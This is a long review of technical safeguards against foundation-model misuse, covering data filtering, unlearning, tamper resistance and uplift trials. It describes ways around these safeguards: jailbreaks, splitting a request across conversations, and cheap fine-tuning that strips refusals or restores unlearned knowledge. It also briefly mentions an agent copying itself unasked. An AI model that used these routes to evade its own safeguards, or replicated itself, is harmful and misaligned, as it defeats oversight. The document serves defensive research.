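# Technical Safeguards Against the Misuse of Foundation Models, and How Research Funders Choose Among Them

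## What misuse safeguards are and where they act

A foundation model is a large artificial-intelligence model, trained on broad data, that people can adapt to many tasks, such as drafting letters, writing software or generating pictures. Misuse safeguards are the technical measures that developers put in and around these models to prevent, limit or detect deliberate harmful use. Developers and governments worry most about fraud, hacking, sexual images of children or of adults who did not consent, and help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Companies build most of the safeguards now in use, and governments and charities fund some of the research behind them.

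Misuse covers only harm that a person intends. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses the word this way in its draft guidelines, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025). If a chatbot gives a nurse the wrong dose and the nurse believes it, the harm to the patient is an accident. If a software agent copies itself to another computer when nobody asked it to, the cause is the model's own behaviour. The International AI Safety Report 2026, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations, classes both cases as "malfunctions", separate from malicious use.

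Some engineering serves all of these purposes, since developers can use the same logs to detect fraud and to find out when an agent has done something it wasn't meant to do. But misuse involves an opponent, who can respond to a refusal by rewording the request, trying again fifty times, and posting the wording that worked. A low rate of harmful answers in everyday traffic is therefore weak evidence that a model resists misuse.

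### One request, from the training data onwards

Suppose someone with no laboratory training asks a chatbot for instructions to recover an infectious virus from its published genetic sequence. The chatbot is a hosted model, which means it runs on its provider's computers and users reach it through an app or a programming interface.

The developer could have guarded against this request before training the model, by removing virology papers from the training data. A model trained on such papers is likely to give better help with virology. Bengio and colleagues judge that this filtering works better against broad fields of knowledge than against narrow behaviours, and that errors are hard to avoid in datasets this large.

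If the model did learn harmful knowledge, the developer can still modify the finished model. Refusal training teaches it to decline harmful requests. Developers usually strengthen this with adversarial training, in which they write jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to answer what it should refuse) and train the model to resist them. Unlearning is more ambitious because it aims to remove the knowledge itself.

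When the novice sends the request, a classifier, a model that labels text as harmful or harmless, can check it before the chatbot processes it, and another can check the answer before the novice reads it. The provider may also limit its most capable biology features to identified and approved users, which is called vetted access, in which case the novice can't use them.

A careful novice would split a harmful request across separate conversations. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a would-be car thief who asks how to get at an ignition switch in one conversation and which wires matter in another. A hobbyist could ask either question. Only a provider that monitors the account across conversations is likely to connect the two, and it can then close the account.

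The remaining safeguards trace where content came from. Developers can put a watermark, a faint statistical pattern, into generated text, images or sound, or attach a record of origin to the file. This does almost nothing about a laboratory protocol, because the damage comes from someone following it. It is more useful against a forged photograph or a cloned voice, where the harm depends on people believing it is real.

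### What is left once the weights are public

Everything above assumes that the provider controls the computer running the model. But some developers publish their models' weights, the numerical parameters that produce a model's answers. Anyone can download, run and alter these open-weight models.

Several safeguards then disappear. Classifiers run separately from the model, so a downloader can leave them out. Vetted access and account monitoring depend on user accounts, which a downloaded model doesn't require. Refusal training remains in the weights, but basic techniques remove it cheaply, according to the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Unlearning has fared little better. In a November update on safeguards in the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) cite research in which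 fine-tuning, a short round of further training, reversed it with fewer than 100 examples. They rate data filtering as more robust for open-weight models. A tamperer can't restore knowledge that the model never learned, and has to supply it instead.

| Safeguard | Where it acts | After the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | Before training | Mostly holds, though further training can add the missing knowledge |
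| Refusal training | In the weights | Weak: fine-tuning removes it cheaply |
| Unlearning | In the weights | Weak: fine-tuning can restore the knowledge |
| Classifiers on requests and answers | On the provider's computers | Gone, unless the downloader chooses to run them |
| Vetted access | At sign-up | Gone |
| Account monitoring | In the provider's logs | Gone |
| Watermarks and records of origin | In the output | Weak: users can alter the model or strip the mark |

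The developer also can no longer fix flaws in every copy of the model once its weights are released. A provider can patch a jailbreak in a hosted model the same week a tester finds it, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have already copied.

Between the two extremes, for example, some providers let customers fine-tune a hosted model through a programming interface. This keeps the provider's screening in place but gives an attacker another way to attack the model.

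### Two official lists, and the fate of one of them

Public bodies have drawn up inventories of these measures that divide the field differently. A NIST appendix lists six groups: improve the training, detect and block misuse, limit access, release in stages, work with outsiders (such as the firms that screen orders for synthetic DNA), and stop or delay development if nothing else is enough. Bengio and colleagues list seventeen techniques, each with a short verdict on the evidence. They rate content filters, for example, as very effective against accidental harm and misuse, but note that the filters use computing power and that some attacks defeat them.

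Several of the seventeen, such as confining an autonomous agent to a closed environment, deal mainly with a model's own behaviour. The 2026 list has no row for vetted access, and the NIST appendix has none for watermarks. Neither ranks its entries by how much further research would improve them, which a funder would want to know.

The NIST document still appears to be a draft. NIST published a first version in July 2024 and a second in January 2025. Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology regulation, lists the comment period for the second as 15 January to 15 March 2025. The document took its definition of a foundation model from Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked on 20 January 2025, five days into that period. In July 2026, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) still cited the second draft, which suggests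 that no final version had replaced it, though one reference list is weak evidence. Even if finalized, the guidelines would be voluntary.

NIST's draft covers only deliberate misuse of large general-purpose models, those with tens of billions of parameters or more, and only the risk that a model adds to existing risk. NIST excludes accidents and smaller specialised models, though it acknowledges that people can misuse many of those models too.

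The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) raised some early complaints about the scope of the first draft, which was written by the US AI Safety Institute (AISI), part of NIST. The think tank wanted NIST to separate risks that a developer can predict, as in drug development, from risks that depend on context, as with chatbots. It also asked for attention to networks of several AI systems, where one misuse can cascade, and for a way to report incidents after release. The second draft does ask developers to pass verified reports of misuse to incident databases and to one another. It is still written mainly for the original developer, but it gives more guidance to cloud companies, app stores and others along the supply chain, a change that the Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) welcomed.

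The point about context seems to me the hardest to meet, and NIST half concedes it.

The request about context is the hardest to meet. NIST itself accepts that misuse risk depends on attackers' motives and resources and on society's defences, as well as on the model. A developer can observe very little about those attackers and defences before release.

### How to measure a safeguard

The most common measure of a safeguard is the attack success rate, the share of attacks that get an answer the safeguard should have blocked. This rate means little without the number of attempts. In their 2025 update, Bengio and colleagues report that skilled attackers get past safeguards about half the time when they have ten attempts. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, that would be a little under 7% per attempt (1 − 0.933¹⁰ ≈ 0.5), so one paper could report 7% and another 50% for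 the same safeguard. This conversion is rough because real attackers learn from their failures.

The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that a safeguard wrongly flags or blocks. Even a low rate causes problems at scale. If ten of a million daily exchanges come from people who mean harm, a classifier that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags one harmless exchange in a thousand will raise about 1,009 alarms, and fewer than one in a hundred will be genuine. The false positive rate should be reported with the attack success rate, because a filter that blocks everything has an attack success rate of zero but also blocks every harmless request.

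Testers also measure how many hours experts need to get past the safeguards. At the UK AI Security Institute, specialists pose as attackers and look for a universal jailbreak, one that works across a wide range of harmful requests. They count it as a success when the answers are nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards. They needed ten minutes for one system and over seven hours for another released six months later. Hours measure effort more directly than a percentage does, but they depend on who is testing. They also cover only the first attacker's effort, because others can copy a jailbreak once it is published.

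The amount of computation a safeguard needs probably influences many decisions about which safeguards to use. Developers filter training data once per dataset, but a classifier runs on every exchange, and nearly all exchanges are harmless. Engineers therefore usually state the extra computation a classifier needs as a percentage of the computation used to answer.

### Defence in depth

Developers combine several safeguards because no single one is reliable, and one can stop what another misses. This approach is called defence in depth. Bengio and colleagues illustrate it as slices of Swiss cheese with holes in different places.

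Safeguards can be layered, for example by combining refusal training, a classifier on requests and a classifier on answers. If each of these three layers misses 10% of attacks and the misses are independent, the share that passes all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%.

If half of each layer's misses are instead attacks that all three layers miss, 5% of all attacks pass every layer. Among the other 95%, each layer misses roughly one in nineteen, and the chance that all three miss the same attack is about 0.015%. The total is slightly over 5%, about fifty times worse than the independent case. Adding a fourth layer that misses the same 5% would barely change the total, but halving the share of attacks that every layer misses would roughly halve it.

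We should expect different safeguards to miss some of the same attacks. If a user splits a harmful request into innocent pieces, each piece can pass refusal training and both classifiers because it really is innocent. A layer therefore adds most when it uses different evidence from the others. Account monitoring draws on weeks of a user's history, so it may miss quite different cases from a filter that checks one message at a time.

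The percentages also make safeguards look more effective than they are. They describe a fixed collection of attacks, but an attacker who finds one of the 5% that get through will use it every time rather than pick attacks at random.

### How much the model would have helped

A safeguard can prevent no more harm than the model would have added. Suppose 1,000 people try to cause serious harm, 1% would succeed using the internet alone, and an unguarded model would raise that to 3%. The model adds 20 successes, and a safeguard that prevents 90% of these would prevent 18. If the model raises the rate only to 1.1%, the same safeguard prevents about one. NIST calls the risk that a model adds marginal risk. It also points out that serious harm often requires equipment, materials and distribution, and that controls on those may matter more than safeguards on the model.

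Safeguards on a hosted model prevent little misuse if an equally capable open-weight model is free to download. The UK AI Security Institute estimates that open models lag behind closed ones by four to eight months. By that estimate, strong safeguards on the leading models mostly give governments and institutions time to prepare.

RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a significant gap in knowledge about how much models help cyberattackers below expert level. AISI commissioned the study, a randomised trial with 157 participants that ran from September 2025 to January 2026, to help fill that gap. In biology there are already several controlled results, which at first seem to conflict.

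The largest laboratory trial is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). It recruited 153 people with hardly any laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. All had internet access, and half also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. Nobody received a protocol or a lesson in technique. The core series of tasks was to grow human cells, assemble DNA and produce a harmless virus of a kind common in gene therapy. Together, these tasks stand in for building a dangerous virus from its genetic sequence.

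About the same share of people finished the sequence with models (four of 77, or 5.2%) as without them (five of 76, or 6.6%). The model group did better at growing cells, 68.8% against 55.3%, but the gap just missed statistical significance. They were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks after the fact, they estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

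The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) instead had non-experts write a protocol for recovering a virus, some using models and a comparison group using only the internet. The odds of producing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times higher with a model (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). This is a large effect, but people often misreport it as "almost five times likelier", which confuses odds with probability. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, odds 4.7 times as high would mean that 54% of the model group did, or 2.7 times the share.

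*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) provides similar evidence. On eight sets of computer-based problems, novices with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with the internet alone. They also beat experts on three of the four sets that had an expert baseline. Although the models' safeguards were on, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information.

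These results are consistent with each other if models help much more with planning than with handling cells and reagents. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, interprets them the same way. A feasible protocol is a real step towards making a virus, but a lot of work remains after it.

I would not lean on the null result too heavily, though.

The null result in the laboratory is weak evidence of no effect, though. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19% of the internet group to finish, but far fewer did, which left their trial with roughly a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The trial would probably have detected a laboratory effect as large as the one AISI found on paper. But it could easily have missed a doubling, which would matter for a weapon that could kill thousands.

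One explanation for why the models helped so little is tacit knowledge, the feel for the work that people get only by doing it. Consistent with this, participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. But the transcripts also contain plain errors, especially in the DNA assembly task, where models often proposed the wrong sequences and reagents. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed those transcripts for the biosecurity group SecureBio and for RAND in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*. They conclude that wrong advice was too common for tacit knowledge to have been the only barrier, and that models from 2026 give more accurate advice. If they are right, the quality of the models was part of what held the novices back in 2025, and a developer who relaxed its safeguards because of that trial would be relying on mistakes that newer models make less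 often.

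## Filtering dangerous material out of training data

Developers can try to keep hazardous knowledge out of a model by filtering its pretraining data. They search the text, discard documents on a dangerous subject and train the model on what remains. The method appeals most to developers who publish their models' weights, but it is expensive to study because each version of a filter requires training a new model from scratch.

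For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues at EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) trained several language models under a computing contract worth $476,000. The models had 6.9 billion parameters each. Some were trained on ordinary data and others on filtered data, and the team published the weights. The filtering targeted virology and laboratory technique that is close to weapons work but fairly harmless in itself, so the results measure a proxy for dangerous knowledge.

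### A keyword screen and a classifier

The training text came to 550 billion tokens (word fragments). Most of it was an English-language web collection of about 410 million documents. The final 50 billion tokens contained more scientific papers, encyclopaedia articles and examples of following instructions.

O'Brien and colleagues built the keyword screen from the research papers behind WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of weapons-related biology. They had a language model extract technical terms from 15,231 of these papers and drop those irrelevant to biological risk. They kept a term only if at least 40% of its occurrences were in hazardous papers rather than general biology papers. Nearly 92% of web documents contained fewer than two of the 6,178 terms on the final list and went into the training data without further screening.

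The team sent documents with two or more terms to a classifier, a small language model they had fine-tuned on about 198,000 labelled documents. A classifier trained only on journal papers would have recognised only journal prose, so the team also had a language model rewrite papers as lectures, articles and exams, and added labelled web pages. The classifier scored each document in chunks, and the team discarded the whole document if any chunk scored above 0.0105 on a scale from 0 to 1. They chose this low threshold because they preferred losing harmless text to keeping hazardous text.

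The strong version of the filter skips the classifier and discards everything the keyword stage flags, 8.42% of web documents and 9.36% of the final-phase data. The weak version treats the web documents the same way but uses the classifier on the final-phase data, discarding 4.96% of it. Building and running the filter took only 0.83% as much computation as training the model, even with both stages applied to all the data.

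### How often the filter is wrong

The keyword screen caught 98% of the hazardous documents in labelled test sets, but only 44% to 58% of the documents it flagged were hazardous, depending on the test set. Hazardous documents are almost certainly much rarer on the real web than in a test set. When the team raised the classifier's threshold to 0.5, the two stages together flagged 0.94% of web documents. By that standard, about eight in nine of the web documents that the strong filter removed were probably harmless.

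The classifier also made odd mistakes. The documents that the weak filter removed from the final phase included a news story about oil prices during the Omicron wave, an encyclopaedia entry on a cancelled basketball tournament and a programmer's question about hiding source code.

Missed documents are the more serious error. If 0.94% of the web collection is hazardous, that is about 3.9 million documents, and a filter that misses 2% of them leaves roughly 77,000 behind. The estimate is rough because O'Brien and colleagues did not measure accuracy on the training data itself. Still, a filter with impressive test scores may leave plenty of hazardous material for a model to learn from, so a better check is to train a model and test it for hazardous knowledge.

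The evidence has a gap for languages other than English, because the web collection and the classifier's training text were both in English. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that translation exercises in the final phase caused some of the false alarms. A virology paper in Chinese or Russian might well contain none of the listed terms and pass the screen without further review. A developer who trains on dozens of languages would need a classifier that works in all of them, and *Deep Ignorance* has no evidence on how well such a classifier would work.

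### What the models lost and what they kept

Three other language models could answer 405 of WMDP-Bio's 1,273 questions from the answer options alone, so O'Brien and colleagues removed those and kept 868. They also ran a version that presents each answer separately and compares the probabilities the model assigns to them. Guessing scores 25% on both versions.

| Filtering | Hazardous biology, multiple choice | Hazardous biology, options scored separately | General ability, average of four tests |
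|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Keywords only, on all data (strong) | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Keywords on web data, both stages in final phase (weak) | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Both stages, on all data | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

The strongly filtered model did no better than guessing when the options were scored separately. On multiple choice, it lost only about 42% of its advantage over guessing, perhaps because a model can still rule out implausible answers. Its general ability barely changed.

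The loss of useful science is harder to judge. The team checked school and college biology separately, but left out virology and medical genomics because they overlap too much with the hazardous questions. These are the subjects where a vaccine researcher would notice the filter. "Inactivated vaccine" is one of the filter's keywords, and the discarded papers include a study of patients with hepatitis B. The results therefore support the claim that filtering spares unrelated knowledge, but they provide very little evidence about its effect on closely related medicine.

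In August 2025, O'Brien and colleagues complained that several leading developers had mentioned filtering without giving precise details of what they removed or how they judged its success. That same month, *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reported that Anthropic had trained pairs of models with and without material on CBRN weapons. Filtering lowered accuracy on hazardous questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Anthropic describes this as a 33% reduction, because guessing would score 25% and the filter removed 2.9 of the 8.7 points above that. Performance on prose, code and general knowledge did not drop significantly. When the researchers filtered more aggressively, the main side effect was worse performance in ordinary chemistry and biology.

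The unfiltered model had little knowledge of the subject, scoring only 33.7%, so this result is weak evidence about how a filter would affect an expert-level model. *Deep Ignorance* has the same problem to a lesser degree. Its unfiltered model scored 43% on the harder multiple-choice questions, while Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size, scored about 65%.

Chen and colleagues also had trouble with labelling. They compared six kinds of classifier on synthetic documents, and the best was a large model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with written instructions on what to flag. It was too expensive to run on the whole training set, so they used a much smaller fine-tuned classifier that had scored almost as well. They then added the large model as a second check, but the resulting filter slightly raised the trained model's score on hazardous questions. They suspect this happened because real web documents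 differ too much from the synthetic ones.

### Attacks on the filtered language models

To test whether an attacker could restore the missing knowledge, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models on the 24,453 hazardous WMDP-Bio papers twice, for a total of 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. For comparison, they also attacked unfiltered models protected by circuit breaking, an unlearning method that scrambles a trained model's internal processing of hazardous text.

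They report that the filtered models resisted the attack for up to the full 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as safeguards added after training did. Harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but didn't raise the filtered models' hazardous-knowledge scores at all. This matters because companies often fine-tune open models for ordinary business reasons.

The team also tried teaching the models false biology, on the theory that wrong beliefs would be harder to correct than ignorance. This made little difference to the attacks, and on some tests it raised the models' scores for hazardous knowledge.

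O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms. Anyone able to run 100 steps can probably run thousands more for very little money. The researchers expect data to be the real obstacle, and point out that WMDP cost more than $200,000 to make. I think that overstates the difficulty, because the sum also paid for the test questions, and the papers used in WMDP came from PubMed, a public index of medical research.

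Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information that the user supplies. The team wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked each one with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. Models with circuit breaking tended to fail even with the abstract, so the two methods protect against different attacks. But no combination of them withstood an attacker who fine-tuned the model and then supplied the abstract.

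O'Brien and colleagues argue that this weakness matters less than it seems, because a person who can find the paper can read it without a model. That argument is convincing for experts but less so for novices. In AISI's trial of virus-recovery protocols, people with models and the internet did much better than people with the internet alone. Models may help partly by finding, explaining and organising text that is already public.

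### Filtering viruses out of protein models

Biologists also use specialised models that learn from protein sequences much as a chatbot learns from text. These can predict how a mutation will change a protein, which helps with drug design but could also help someone alter a pathogen. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* found safeguards on 95% of frontier language models but on only 1.4% of other biological models.

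*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, October 2026) reports AISI's test of filtering on such models. The researchers trained versions of ESM-2, a widely used protein model, at five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. The broadest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, which made up 4.8% of about 50 million sequences. The narrowest removed only proteins from virus families that infect humans, or 0.11% of the sequences.

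One test measured the correlation between each model's ranking of mutations and laboratory measurements, where 1 is perfect agreement. The correlation for viral proteins rose by 0.196 from the smallest to the largest unfiltered model, but by only 0.071 when all viral proteins were filtered out. For non-viral proteins, it rose by about 0.23 with or without filtering. Filtering was therefore selective, and its effect grew with model size. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, found the same trend in language models when they removed medical text token by token. They estimate that a 1.8-billion-parameter model needed 7,000 times as much computation to learn medicine with the filter.

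The average for viral proteins hides large differences between families. The largest model's correlation fell by 0.342 for retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, but by only 0.018 for the influenza family, so the average offers little reassurance to a government worried about pandemic influenza. Retroviruses were the only family for which Maiwald and colleagues could be confident of any loss on this test. The unfiltered models were also best at filling in missing parts of retrovirus sequences, and a filter can remove only what a model would otherwise have learned.

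Fine-tuning on the withheld viral proteins then restored the lost performance. Restoring the 3-billion-parameter model, the most expensive case, took 14 to 24 exaFLOPs (billions of billions of arithmetic operations), or $47 to $79 of rented computing. An attacker could recover part of the lost performance without any viral data. Fine-tuning on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins closed 63% of the original gap in predicting viral mutations. The same training also improved the unfiltered model, which stayed ahead.

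Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, found that fine-tuning could sometimes quickly recover knowledge excluded from the training data, and that simple statistical probes could find hazard-related signals inside models as released. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* concludes that filtering slows or deters attackers but doesn't block them when the data are public and the weights are open.

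### Why one filter looks more durable

Much of the difference may come from when each team stopped training. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, the attack on the language models used about 13 exaFLOPs, slightly less than the lowest estimate for full recovery in the largest protein model. That recovery took roughly 0.8 to 1.3 billion tokens, compared with 305 million in the language attack. O'Brien and colleagues might also have seen their filter fail if they had trained for three or four times as long. This is conjecture, but testing it would take little compute.

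The two papers describe the language result differently. O'Brien and colleagues claim resistance for up to 10,000 steps, whereas Maiwald and colleagues treat 10,000 steps as enough to recover the lost performance, for less than $100 if the attacker already has suitable data.

The attackers' data differed as well. Maiwald and colleagues gave the protein models all 434,907 viral sequences that the main filter had withheld. The language models got back 24,453 papers, although the strong filter had removed about 34 million web documents, most of them probably harmless. The protein attack also trained the models to fill in missing parts of a sequence, a skill that one of the tests measured, while the language models were trained on papers and then tested with questions. Both differences would make the protein filter look weaker, but nobody has measured by how much.

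A more speculative explanation is that the two kinds of knowledge differ. Proteins across all of life share statistical regularities, so a model trained without viruses may already have most of what it needs to predict viral proteins, whereas a fact about one experiment has to come from a document that mentions it. The partial recovery from non-viral data fits this idea. But when Maiwald and colleagues filtered out only some virus families, the damage stayed mostly within those families, which suggests that the models do not transfer much from one family to another.

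The attack might become expensive on large enough models. Recovery cost three to six times as much at 3 billion parameters as at 650 million, but the larger model also needs about four times the computation per token, which could account for most of the increase. Full recovery at the largest size took at most 0.42% of the tokens used in pretraining. If the same share held for a language model that cost $50 million to train, the attack would cost up to about $200,000, which would stop most amateurs but not a state. This estimate is a very large extrapolation from a result based on one training run per model.

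### Knowledge and behaviour

Some experimental evidence supports Bengio and colleagues' judgement that filtering works better on broad fields than on narrow behaviours. O'Brien and colleagues tried to make two 1.7-billion-parameter models comply with harmful requests. Another team had trained both models, one of them on data without toxic and harmful text. That model resisted fine-tuning only slightly better than the other, and it was much more vulnerable to prompts that included examples of a model complying.

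They hypothesize that compliance and rudeness require no particular facts, so a model can learn them from a handful of examples, whereas detailed virology comes from a small set of documents that a developer can find and remove. If they are right, filtering would do little to prevent fraud. Writing a convincing scam email takes the same skills as writing an honest business letter, and a developer could not remove business letters from the training data and still sell a useful model.

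## Unlearning and tamper resistance in open-weight models

Unlearning takes much less compute than filtering, because a developer who discovers hazardous knowledge in a finished model can train it for a few hundred more steps instead of retraining it from scratch. Research on unlearning still relies heavily on one early paper, *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024), which introduced both a test of hazardous knowledge and a technique for unlearning it.

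### The WMDP test

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) has 3,668 multiple-choice questions. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026), a later paper that uses the test, counts nearly 2,000 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. The rest cover biology, and O'Brien and colleagues used them to test their filters. The questions are a proxy because they test expert knowledge related to weapons work but leave out the most dangerous details. Specialists flagged sensitive questions for removal, and two more specialists checked every biology and chemistry question.

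After the checks, Li and colleagues held back 122 biology questions that they considered too sensitive to publish. They used these to test whether the public questions are a good proxy for the sensitive ones. A 7-billion-parameter language model scored about the same on both sets, before and after unlearning. This is good evidence for the proxy, though it comes from a single small model.

A multiple-choice test can't show whether a model would guide someone through a long project, and Li and colleagues warn that a low score could give a false sense of safety. High scores can also mislead, because models can guess some answers from the options alone.

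### How RMU works

As a model reads, each of its layers turns every token into a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes them to the next layer. Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) fine-tunes the model until these numbers go badly wrong on hazardous text and stay as they were on everything else. The training lowers a loss with two parts:

L_forget = average of ‖M_new(t) − c·u‖² over the tokens t of hazardous text

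L_retain = average of ‖M_new(t) − M_old(t)‖² over the tokens t of ordinary text

L = L_forget + α·L_retain

M_new(t) denotes the activations at one chosen layer of the model in training, and M_old(t) denotes those at the same layer of the original model. The vector u is a random direction, drawn once at the start, and c sets how far training pushes activations along it. The first part of the loss shrinks as the activations on a virology paper approach c·u, which carries no useful information for the later layers. The second part shrinks as the activations on ordinary text return to their original values, and α sets the weight of this second part.

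An earlier version of RMU steered activations towards those of a novice in the subject. Li and colleagues found that the direction of steering made no difference and that the benefit came from making the activations very large. This suggests that RMU works more by disrupting the later layers than by deleting facts. The training also changes only three layers.

The team took the hazardous text from the research papers behind the biology questions and from passages about hacking found on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The ordinary text came from Wikipedia. They did not try to unlearn chemistry because they were unsure the benefit would justify the damage to the model's general ability.

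| Model | Hazardous biology | Hazardous cybersecurity | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7% → 31.2% | 44.0% → 28.2% | 58.1% → 57.1% |
| Yi-34B | 75.3% → 30.7% | 49.7% → 29.0% | 72.6% → 70.6% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8% → 34.0% | 52.0% → 30.8% | 68.2% → 67.1% |

Guessing scores 25% on all three tests. MMLU covers 57 subjects, and its average doesn't show some losses in individual subjects. RMU greatly lowered scores in introductory virology and computer security, which medical students and network administrators need to know. When the team used RMU to remove knowledge of law in a trial, the jurisprudence score, which they had meant to keep, fell from 71.3% to 37.0%.

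Even so, this was a clear advance. Of the three older methods that Li and colleagues tried on Zephyr-7B, the one that removed the most biology knowledge still left the model with a biology score of 43.8%. It also lowered the model's general knowledge score by seven points and removed nearly all its ability to hold a conversation.

### Hidden or removed

A low score may mean that the knowledge has left the weights, or that the weights still contain it but the model fails to produce it. Li and colleagues had some evidence for removal. Simple classifiers they trained to read the right answers off the model's activations did barely better than guessing. Their automated search for jailbreaks broke the original Yi-34B in under 50 steps but got only gibberish from the unlearned version after 2,500. However, they tried just one prompt in each field, and they conceded that RMU may obscure knowledge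 more than it removes it.

In an appendix experiment, an unlearned model's score recovered after fine-tuning on the cybersecurity text. This is a problem for open-weight models, since anyone with the weights can fine-tune them. But it doesn't settle whether unlearning had removed the knowledge, because the fine-tuning could have taught it again.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, found a way to separate the two explanations. Their example is the founding of the World Health Organization in 1948. Unlearning has removed this fact only if the final weights would have been the same, apart from chance, if the true year had been 1949. Formally, the mutual information between the final weights and the answer must be zero, or I(U(θ); Y) = 0, where θ is the trained weights, U is the unlearning process and Y is the answer. Mutual information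 is zero when knowing one quantity doesn't help predict the other.

Nobody can directly check whether unlearning has removed facts from a model's weights, so Deeb and Roger test it indirectly. They unlearn a set of unrelated facts, such as the years of different events, then retrain the model on four-fifths of them and ask about the rest. Because the facts are unrelated, the retraining can't teach the model the remaining fifth. If the model now gets those right, they must have been in the weights all along.

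The test covered RMU and two other unlearning methods on Llama 3 8B, using historical dates, general knowledge and a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. In every case, accuracy returned to at least 88% of what the original model scored after the same retraining. This ratio overstates the recovery a little because it includes correct guesses. If the original scored 60%, a model that had lost everything would still score 25% by guessing, which is 42% of the original's score. A figure of 88% would then mean that about four-fifths of the real knowledge had come back, so most of it had only been hidden.

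Other studies also found that further training can restore unlearned knowledge. According to the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples restores most of the hazardous capability of a model treated with RMU. Unrelated examples can't teach a model virology, so the knowledge must have remained in the model. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) tested five common unlearning methods on a model with 3 billion parameters that scored zero on the unlearned facts. Retraining it on a tenth of those facts raised its accuracy on the others above 60% in the worst case. Retraining on harmless data also restored the knowledge for most of the methods, just as it undid circuit breaking in O'Brien and colleagues' tests.

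Some tests make unlearning look more effective than it is. Researchers often teach a model invented facts and then remove them, which makes the experiment easier to control. Deeb and Roger's results suggest that such recently taught facts are easier to erase than what a model learned in pretraining, including what it knows about weapons.

It is less clear why the knowledge returns so easily. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* describes one explanation, worked out for a single popular method, in which unlearning leaves the weights in a narrow minimum that a small change can move them out of. One remedy is to train for a wide, flat minimum by finding the small change in the weights that would do the most damage and training the model to withstand it. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) proposes a different remedy but still calls the mechanism poorly understood.

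Unlearning can still be useful on a hosted model, which is what Li and colleagues designed RMU for. The provider can apply it again after a customer fine-tunes the model, but can't do so on a copy that someone has downloaded. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) shows that reapplying it can take little compute. The paper's method, K-FADE, doesn't survive full fine-tuning either, but the provider can save the change it made to the weights and add it back afterwards, which largely restores the effect.

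### Rehearsing the attack

If fine-tuning undoes a safeguard, a developer can include fine-tuning attacks in the training. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, built the best-known version, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR). It works as follows:

1. The developer applies an ordinary safeguard, which needn't be robust.
2. The developer simulates an attacker by fine-tuning a copy of the model for 64 steps.
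3. A penalty measures how much hazardous ability the attacked copy has regained.
4. The developer adjusts the original weights, not the copy's, so that the same attack would achieve less. A second penalty keeps the model's behaviour on ordinary text close to what it was.
5. The developer repeats this for 750 rounds with a varied set of attacks.

TAR trains the weights θ to minimise λ₁·E[L_TR(attack(θ))] + λ₂·L_retain(θ), where E is the average over the simulated attacks, L_TR is the penalty for successful tampering, and the two λs set the balance between robustness and usefulness. Calculating exactly how a small change in θ would alter the result of 64 further training steps takes far too much computation. TAR therefore treats each attack as a fixed shift added to the weights, finds the adjustment that would improve the attacked copy, and applies it to the original.

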